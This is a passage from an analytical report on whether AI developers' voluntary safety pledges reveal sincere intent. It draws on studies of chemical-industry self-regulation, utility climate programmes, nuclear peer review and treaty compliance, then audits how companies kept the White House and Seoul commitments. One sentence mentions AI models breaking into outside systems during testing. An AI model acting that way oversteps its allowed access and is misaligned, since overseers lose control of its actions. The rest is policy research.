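The small audience is a better argument that Anthropic was sincere. Most people had never heard of the company in 2022, so it could expect little immediate public credit for delaying a product they didn't know existed. It has since received plenty, from CSET and from its chief executive's retelling, but it could hardly have counted on that. The delay therefore looks more like an attempt to reduce risk than to gain publicity, though Anthropic may plausibly also have wanted to keep safety-minded staff and investors.

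The delay may have gained less time than Amodei believes. Competitors can react to an unreleased model if they hear about it, and some observers suspect that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because its staff had learned how good Claude was. Even if that is true, it wouldn't change what the delay reveals about Anthropic's intentions.

### The dispute between Toner and Altman

Toner was a director of OpenAI when she co-wrote the paper, which praised a competitor's restraint and compared OpenAI unfavourably with it. In an email seen by the New York Times and described by Futurism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper put OpenAI at risk because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work about how the public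 can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

Toner later made the more serious accusation that, after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other board members to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days after employees revolted.

The paper was probably not the main cause of Altman's dismissal. Axios (2023) called it one source of tension, and Toner described years of behaviour that had left four directors unable to believe what he told them.

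The email shows that Altman cared what regulators might think of OpenAI's safety record, and that he expected a director's opinion to influence them. In the decision rule, this is evidence that P was important to him. We can infer almost nothing about R from it, because a chief executive who worried deeply about AI risk would also dislike public criticism from his board during an investigation.

### Signals that are hard to fake

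A safety measure can discourage imitators by being expensive or by being difficult for them to carry out at all. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) illustrates the second with Thomson's gazelles, which jump high into the air when they see a predator. The jump shows that a gazelle is fit enough to escape, and a slow gazelle can't do it convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways to look at the same thing, since both deter false signals.

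Any company can publish ethical principles, whatever its motives. Anthropic's public challenge to break its classifiers was harder to fake, because useless classifiers would probably have failed within hours. The challenge tested how well the classifiers worked, but it didn't show why Anthropic built them, since a company with good engineers that was indifferent to safety could have done just as well.

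Rosenstock doubts that outsiders can ever detect intentions directly. Even sincere principles may not predict what a company will do. Rosenstock suggests looking instead for visible conduct that a company would find hard to produce unless its work were safer. That may be enough for a regulator to judge whether a safeguard works, but it isn't enough to judge whether the company will keep the safeguard after the rewards disappear.

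Rewarding a signal also makes it less reliable over time. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the usual example, British colonial officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Frontier safety frameworks may have become less informative in a similar way. The first company to publish one stood out from its competitors. Others have since followed, and California now requires large developers to write one, so having a framework no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, though its content still can.

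Vague promises are especially easy to weaken. Rosenstock compares a kilogram with a looser unit such as a bushel, which a dishonest seller can shrink a little at a time without anyone objecting. The Joint Commitment's promise of "robust" controls is closer to a bushel than a kilogram. A company can also mislead people without lying, for example by publishing the safety tests its model did well on and omitting related ones it did badly on.

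### Wealth, audiences and existing practice

Rich companies can afford more safety measures that signal commitment than poor ones can. An audit that is a serious sacrifice for a start-up may be trivial for a large developer, so paying for it might show that the developer is wealthy rather than that it cares about safety.

In the example of the delayed release, suppose the indifferent company is so rich that a month's delay costs it the equivalent of only 8. It could wait 12.5 months, while the careful company would give up after 10. Outsiders who trusted whoever waited longest would trust the wrong company. The share of its resources that a company gave up would be a better guide, but companies rarely publish enough to calculate it.

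A signal also fails if it is so expensive that careful companies can't send it and survive. Rosenstock points out that a costly measure may prevent a company from competing successfully. If regulators required a year's delay as proof of good faith, they might drive the most careful small developers out of the market.

The same action can mean different things to different people. Amodei says Anthropic's support for particular chip policies made some of its chip suppliers "very angry". Officials worried about national security might have found the same position reassuring, and more convincing because it angered Anthropic's suppliers.

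Governments can also interpret a company's caution in different ways. A developer that insists on limits for its models may look responsible to one customer and unreliable to another. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, examines laws the United States could use to treat a company as a supply chain risk.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that businesses may think about costs differently from governments and that not all signals are intentional. A delay caused by a software fault, for example, can look like caution, and a company that benefits from this misreading has little reason to correct it.

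Finally, a promise to continue an existing practice reveals little about a company's motives. A company that already tests whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons gives up nothing today by promising to continue, so outsiders learn nothing beyond what the testing had already shown them. The promise can still matter later if breaking it would embarrass the company.

Protecting unreleased model weights, as companies pledged to the White House, was probably worthwhile on commercial grounds alone. Outsiders would learn more about a company's motives from its response to the pledge if the protection became too expensive to justify on those grounds.

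## Voluntary programmes and treaties outside AI: do those who join behave differently?

AI companies have made safety promises only since 2023, so there is little behaviour to test the theory against. Chemical companies, electric utilities and national governments have made similar promises for decades, and researchers have compared those that joined with those that didn't.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

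In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies were already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for their competitors' accidents. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

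The programme set out more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution. A company could satisfy the pollution code by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

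King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Large, well-known firms were more likely to join the programme, as were firms that polluted more than their size and type of business would predict.

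After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have truthfully advertised large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused.

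In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of decline.

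Their method was meant to account for firms choosing whether to join. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains it using Dow Chemical as an example. If local officials force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That makes Dow's plant in Louisiana more likely to be in the programme, for a reason that shouldn't directly affect how much it pollutes. If such plants pollute more or less than others, the programme is probably the cause.

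This reasoning fails if Dow responds to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. Pollution there would rise, and the method would wrongly count the rise as an effect of Responsible Care. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its calculations and increases in pollution of 7–9% in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

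In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), used a similar method on 2,963 plants but got a different result, finding that membership made accidents less likely. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, the programme worked best where members already had a selfish reason to follow it.

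The membership pattern suggests that some firms joined for protection. Heavy polluters have more to fear from lawsuits and campaigners, and they can cite their membership of a respected programme in their defence. But they also have more to learn from cleaner firms, so joining alone doesn't show bad faith. Members' emissions didn't fall any faster after they joined, which is stronger evidence of bad faith, although firms can also mean well and fail. The association eventually required every member to have independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005.

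The evidence on voluntary programmes beyond Responsible Care is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or counterproductive.

### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

From 1995 to 2000, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for utilities to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable emission permits, and the industry wanted to show that it didn't need one. The department agreed that voluntary efforts "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility chose its own target and could leave at any time without penalty.

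Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, examined 132 large investor-owned utilities. By the voluntary programme's official launch in March 1995, 62 had joined; 21 joined later and 49 never did. Participants as a group did no better than non-participants. However, the early joiners emitted significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than non-participants, while the late joiners did not.

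The early joiners had more political reasons to take part. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their states. Many had already invested in pollution controls and hoped for credit for their reductions under any future law.

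The late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the non-participants. By October 1996 the department was saying that the programme's pledges amounted to almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally in 1992. A utility that joined after that could share the credit and reasonably expect nobody to notice if it did nothing. Staying out had also become riskier, because a non-profit had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly for not taking part.

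The estimated benefit of joining early is too large to take literally. It implies that an average utility's emissions would have fallen by 70%, from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour to 0.204. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe this as a decrease of 14.1%, which is the total spread evenly over five years. Their calculation doesn't include each utility's emission rate before the programme, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. With only 21 late joiners, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement among them.

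Even so, the study is a reason not to treat a strategic motive as proof of an empty promise. The utilities with the most to gain politically were the ones that seem to have cut their emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that a utility could have made the same improvements without signing anything, so even the early joiners probably cared what regulators thought of them. An AI company that publishes a safety framework to head off a law might also follow it, especially if officials are watching closely.

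The early joiners also kept contributing while others contributed little, which we would not expect from the experiments on conditional cooperation. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners tolerated this because they had more at stake. If a prominent utility had left in protest, the programme might have collapsed and the industry might have faced the regulation it was trying to avoid.

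### When regulators are watching

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower fines to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, treated use of this policy as a commitment to self-regulate. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which ones followed through.

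Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

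Monitoring helped while threats didn't, perhaps because a company that expects regular inspections has to worry about its conduct after it makes a promise. A company that makes a promise under threat can get what it wants as soon as officials accept the promise. For AI, this suggests that a government might achieve more by checking what companies do than by pressing them to sign another pledge.

The study can't rule out that facilities that volunteered without being threatened were more conscientious all along, and regulators don't choose at random which sites to inspect. Reporting a violation could also be strategic, because regulators later made fewer inspections of facilities that reported one, and many of the reported violations were minor.

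### Nuclear operators as "hostages of each other"

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included staff from other utilities spent days inspecting a plant and graded it. INPO then revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

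The utilities had good reason to care about each other's plants. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Under federal law, they would also have had to help pay for any damage that exceeded the plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer required its customers to belong to INPO and considered the grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection could raise a utility's premiums as well as embarrass it.

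INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the agency ordered the plant to shut down. Peer pressure alone was not always enough, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect, until the NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

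INPO is a useful case for separating signalling from partner retention. It kept its grades confidential, so a utility could gain little public credit from a good one. But the utility still had to satisfy its peers, its insurer and, if things went badly, its regulator. All of them could cause it problems, so even a utility that cared nothing for safety would have had reason to do well.

Plants became more reliable during the 1980s, and Rees gave INPO much of the credit. But every utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. His account is persuasive about how the pressure worked, but it can't establish how much safer INPO made the plants.

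Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, have compliance judged impartially, often by third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Early Responsible Care lacked impartial judgement of compliance, while INPO had its inspectors and a government regulator, the NRC.

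### Do treaties change states or attract compliant ones?

Political scientists have debated the same problem in treaties. By the early 1990s, many had noticed that states usually keep their international promises. Some concluded that punishment was mostly unnecessary, since violations tended to come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with treaties because they promise only what they would have done anyway. The three defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country already planning to cut its emissions by 5% signs a treaty that requires a 5% cut, it will comply, but the treaty has a depth of zero. A treaty that required a 30% cut would be deeper, but it would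 also give the country more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

Perfect compliance can therefore be a sign of an unambitious agreement. The Paris climate agreement lets each government decide what to pledge, and scholars quoted by Harstad (2022) predicted that many would use this discretion to limit what they offered. AI companies have much the same discretion when they write their own frameworks, so a company with an excellent record of keeping its promises may have promised very little.

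A treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change their behaviour, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Comparing members with non-members doesn't solve the problem because of selection bias, as countries that already comply may be more likely to join. Suppose 40 out of 100 countries have no restrictions on foreign payments and sign a treaty banning such restrictions, while the other 60 have restrictions and refuse to sign. Every signatory complies and every non-signatory would be in violation, but the treaty hasn't changed any country's policy.

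The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Countries can delay accepting indefinitely and keep their existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement. Acceptance is therefore voluntary, and researchers can compare countries that have accepted with those that haven't.

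In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement, under which countries agree not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Using records from more than a hundred countries over roughly three decades, she found that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, even after she accounted for economic conditions and other measurable differences. Governments were also more likely to accept the obligation and to comply with it if others in their region did. Simmons thought they were protecting their reputation with investors, who could take their money elsewhere, and found little sign that pressure from the Fund was responsible.

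In *Do Treaties Screen or Constrain?* (2005), Jana von Stein objected that governments which accept Article VIII may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, such as how committed their leaders are to open markets. To account for these differences, she used a statistical model that estimates the decisions to sign and to comply together. In this model, the commitment appeared to do little by itself to constrain governments. On this account, Article VIII mainly screens countries by attracting those that would have complied anyway.

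Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about the hidden differences. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found that the commitment had an effect. They also argued, probably rightly, that a treaty can both screen who joins and constrain those who do. But neither method fully solves the problem of hidden differences that von Stein raised, since matching can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

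Because of screening, if researchers found that a company's promise had no effect on its behaviour, they would have no grounds for calling the company insincere. A sincere company would have tested its models even without promising to. A promise that does change behaviour may come from a company that cares less about the danger and more about its reputation or its partners.

Differences in who joins can bias comparisons between members and non-members in either direction. Article VIII seems to have attracted the countries most likely to comply, while Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters. A simple comparison might therefore overstate the treaty's effect and understate the chemical programme's. Both patterns are plausible for AI, since companies that already do a lot of safety work can sign without changing much, and those with a poor reputation may need to sign to deflect criticism.

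### How AI differs

King and Lenox could compare hundreds of firms, but only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and most of the leading ones have signed the same joint pledges. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Evidence about AI will therefore probably look more like Rees's case study than a statistical comparison. The small number of companies may still help the promises work, because a firm that does nothing is easier to notice among a dozen than among 1,500.

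The environmental studies could also compare toxic emissions, because plants had to report them whether or not they had joined a programme. The worst harms AI companies promise to prevent, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are rare or have never happened, so outsiders mostly have to count tests, staff and security controls. Responsible Care's members could adopt many such practices without reducing their pollution any faster than their competitors did.

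Models have broken into outside systems during testing, but even a count of those incidents could be misleading, because a company that monitors its models closely will find and disclose more of them. King and Lenox had a similar problem, since Responsible Care's members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Like the early Responsible Care programme, the White House pledges of 2023 and the Joint Commitment of 2026 set no fixed penalty for a company that signs and does nothing. California's SB 53 adds fines, but these are much milder than the NRC's power to close a reactor. AI companies also depend less on each other's safety than nuclear utilities, which mostly served separate regions and could recover much of the cost of safety through regulated prices. A frontier developer competes with its rivals for the same customers and might gain from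 a rival's accident, unless the public blamed the whole industry, as it blamed the chemical industry after Bhopal.

AI companies and their promises also change much faster. Responsible Care took 16 years from its launch to make outside certification mandatory, and the Climate Challenge ran for five years under largely the same terms. Anthropic was on the third version of its safety policy less than two and a half years after publishing the first. A study that followed an AI company for as long as King and Lenox followed chemical plants would cover several different promises and models with very different abilities.

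## How far AI companies have kept their promises

In the most complete check on the 2023 White House commitments, companies scored about half the available points on average. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers, and answered each one for all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers; the whole team settled the rest.

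| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
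| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%, though the abstract on the publisher's page gives 52%. (The group averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%, so its listed score is probably a mistake.)

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments. That group included the leading developers, while several later signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mainly build products for businesses. The gap may therefore reflect which companies signed first, a selection problem that also complicates research on treaties.

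The companies scored lowest on securing unreleased model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, although every signatory had promised one.

Some of these zeros are less serious than they look, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models and some signatories barely develop models at all. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but this overstates how well they did, because half of them had no audio or image models to watermark and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84%.

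### Why silence doesn't prove that a company broke its promise

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. A company might keep quiet about its security because describing it would help thieves, or because it can't disclose what it has shared with a government.

A company that discloses nothing about a safety measure is more likely to have it anyway if companies rarely publicise that measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 companies have an insider-threat programme but only 12 of them disclose it. Of the 88 companies that disclose nothing, 48 (55%) still have a programme. Now suppose 60 companies have tested what their models can do and 57 of them publish the results. Only 3 of the 43 silent companies (7%) have done the tests. This is why a score of zero for security is much weaker evidence that a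 company has done nothing than a zero for public reporting.

A company can also score highly without behaving well, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

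The scores also don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs that month. xAI had only a draft and didn't finish it until August.

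Twenty companies eventually signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that published a framework and names six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

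The companies that didn't publish a framework by the deadline probably expected few consequences for ignoring it. The effort of writing one probably didn't stop them, because Cohere met this part of the pledge with a framework that Stelling and colleagues scored at 8%. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it signed the European code of practice, which requires companies to supply one to the regulator.

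xAI's case shows how little a company can gain or lose by meeting such a deadline. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. In July 2025, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. It also released the model without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

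### What the frameworks actually promise

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little in it. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for this work. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

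Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it later rewrote.

These scores measure the commitments companies wrote down, not whether they kept them. A low score can also reflect the industry's youth, since nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore promise considerably more by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

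Vague wording makes compliance hard to judge. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven had nothing on internal audits. California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies on what they do as well as what they promise. For the latest edition, from summer 2026, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, from safety tests to whistleblower protection. The institute collected this evidence up to 3 June, before that summer's incidents and pauses.

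In the latest safety grades, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies and gave OpenAI a C+.

A company can get a bad grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments, so it couldn't miss their deadline. The reviewers' most direct criticism of how companies treat their commitments was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. Those companies mostly rewrote the pledges before they had to keep them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable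 replacement.

In its response to the index's survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Most pledges emphasise testing before public release, but such testing can miss a period when the company's own staff already rely on the model. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use.

Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some of the indicators, because Mistral releases open-weight models. But it could still have published the framework it promised, as Meta did while releasing open models.

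The institute has a stake in some of what it grades. One indicator is whether companies answered its survey, and another is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement it organised calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are only two of the 37 indicators, and the reviewers could weight them as they liked. A bigger weakness is that the institute can't verify companies' claims. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but at least in Anthropic's case, that status rests on the company's own survey answer.

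### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people aligned with human intentions. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Keeping this promise would be far more expensive than publishing a policy, because the company couldn't use the researchers' chips for its products.

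The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

Altman first replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. OpenAI can fairly argue that the computing power was never meant for one team, since the original announcement had said that many teams would contribute. But "safety efforts" is a much broader category than superalignment and could include the filters and product tests that OpenAI would need anyway. Altman gave no figures that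 would let anyone check.

The original wording was also so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI never said publicly whether it would supply the computing power evenly, at 5% a year, or mostly near the end, and the four years don't run out until July 2027. The pledge became easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing capacity tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be about 2% of what it had in 2025.

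If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI's leaders didn't value this research enough to protect it from competing demands. They may have come to doubt that the team could use so much computing power well, but then they should have said so. The announcement also advertised jobs, and access to scarce chips strongly attracts researchers. OpenAI benefited as soon as people joined, but the promise became harder to keep later, when product teams wanted the same chips.

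### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's promise to publish safety reports was much easier to keep. In the White House commitments, it had agreed to publish a report, including its safety evaluations, for every significant new public release within their scope. At Seoul, it had promised to be transparent about how it was implementing its safety commitments.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report. Paying subscribers and developers got access first, and anyone could use it within days. Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that the six-page card gave little detail on dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

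Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing. In August, after 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, Google told *TIME* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

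The company may well have run the tests, in which case the delay endangered nobody directly. But it had promised to publish a report, and a company can't reasonably avoid that by calling a model experimental while offering it to the public. The label lets a company decide when its obligation begins. OpenAI used a different label the same spring, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

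Google had little to gain by hiding a six-page document, so the most likely explanation is that it was in a hurry. Finishing the report first would have delayed a leading model by up to three weeks in a close race. Commitments can become harder to keep when they would delay the launch of a finished product.

### Do companies keep cheap and visible promises more often?

If companies make promises mainly to impress people, they are likely to keep the ones that are easy to see and take little money or effort, and neglect the rest. Wang and colleagues' results seem to fit this at first. The counts below come from their study, but the estimates of money and effort are rough judgements.

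| Promise | Cost | Easy for outsiders to see? | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | Low | Yes | 16 |
| Report what models can do | Low | Yes | 16 |
| Report what models shouldn't be used for | Low | Yes | 15 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low | Yes | 0 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | High | Partly | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | Moderate | No | 2 |
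| Run an insider-threat programme | High | No | 1 |

The comparison between visible and hidden promises is close to circular because the researchers gave points only for what companies had disclosed. Hidden measures would score badly even if every company had taken them. For example, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not say which members had done so or what they had shared.

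A fairer test is to compare promises that are about equally visible. Among these, cost alone doesn't explain which ones companies keep. Watermarking takes substantial engineering, yet the companies with audio or image models averaged 84% on it. Rewards for people who report flaws cost a large company little and work only if the public knows about them, but companies averaged only 34% on that commitment, and eight scored zero.

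Commercial benefit better explains which promises companies kept. Every company published a report on what its model can do, because such a report also advertises the model. Six of the eight relevant companies helped run an industry standards group that supported watermarking. But inviting outsiders to find faults mostly brings bad publicity, at least in the short term.

### What the record suggests about motive

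A company that only wanted to reduce risk would keep the promises that protect people most, whether or not outsiders could check. It might be late with paperwork, but it would be unlikely to neglect security or deny its safety researchers the resources they need. Google's handling of Gemini fits this description if the company ran the tests before the release. OpenAI's handling of its compute pledge is harder to reconcile with it, because the pledge was expensive, difficult to verify and addressed the danger the company had called most serious.

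The signalling view predicts that companies will do most while people are watching. The rush to publish frameworks just before the French summit fits this prediction. However, a company trying to look responsible should also have taken easy steps to improve its image. Apple could probably have raised its 13% score with a few pages on its website, and Google could have avoided months of criticism by publishing a short document three weeks earlier. One explanation is that most of the reward comes from signing. Newspapers cover the ceremony, but hardly anyone checks two years later, so a company that cares only about its image has little reason to follow through.

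If companies want to keep partners, they will probably be most reliable about promises that a partner can check and cares about. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A specific official at the institute would notice if that access stopped. Nobody had that role for the White House commitments, and the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025. Two months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its report, though competition explains the timing at least as well as the change of administration does.

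## What AI companies did when rivals did not match them or governments changed their demands

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed what AI companies could gain from the White House commitments. The officials who had obtained the promises left, and their successors cared more about speed. Under the decision rule, companies should then have dropped safety measures they had adopted mainly to please those officials and kept those they valued enough for reducing risk.

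### The change of government in January 2025

Before Trump's inauguration, reporters asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* gives their answers. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to posts in which Sam Altman had congratulated Trump. IBM responded by arguing against mandatory outside audits.

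These answers were a poor guide to what the companies did. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia all scored far lower than Anthropic in Wang and colleagues' study of the same commitments. A company that planned to keep its commitments also had little reason to praise the previous government's programme to an incoming president who disliked it.

The companies' next actions were mixed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, and OpenAI added similar protections to ChatGPT agent in July. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the report it had promised. OpenAI gave itself more discretion in April over how to respond to careless rivals, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to comply.

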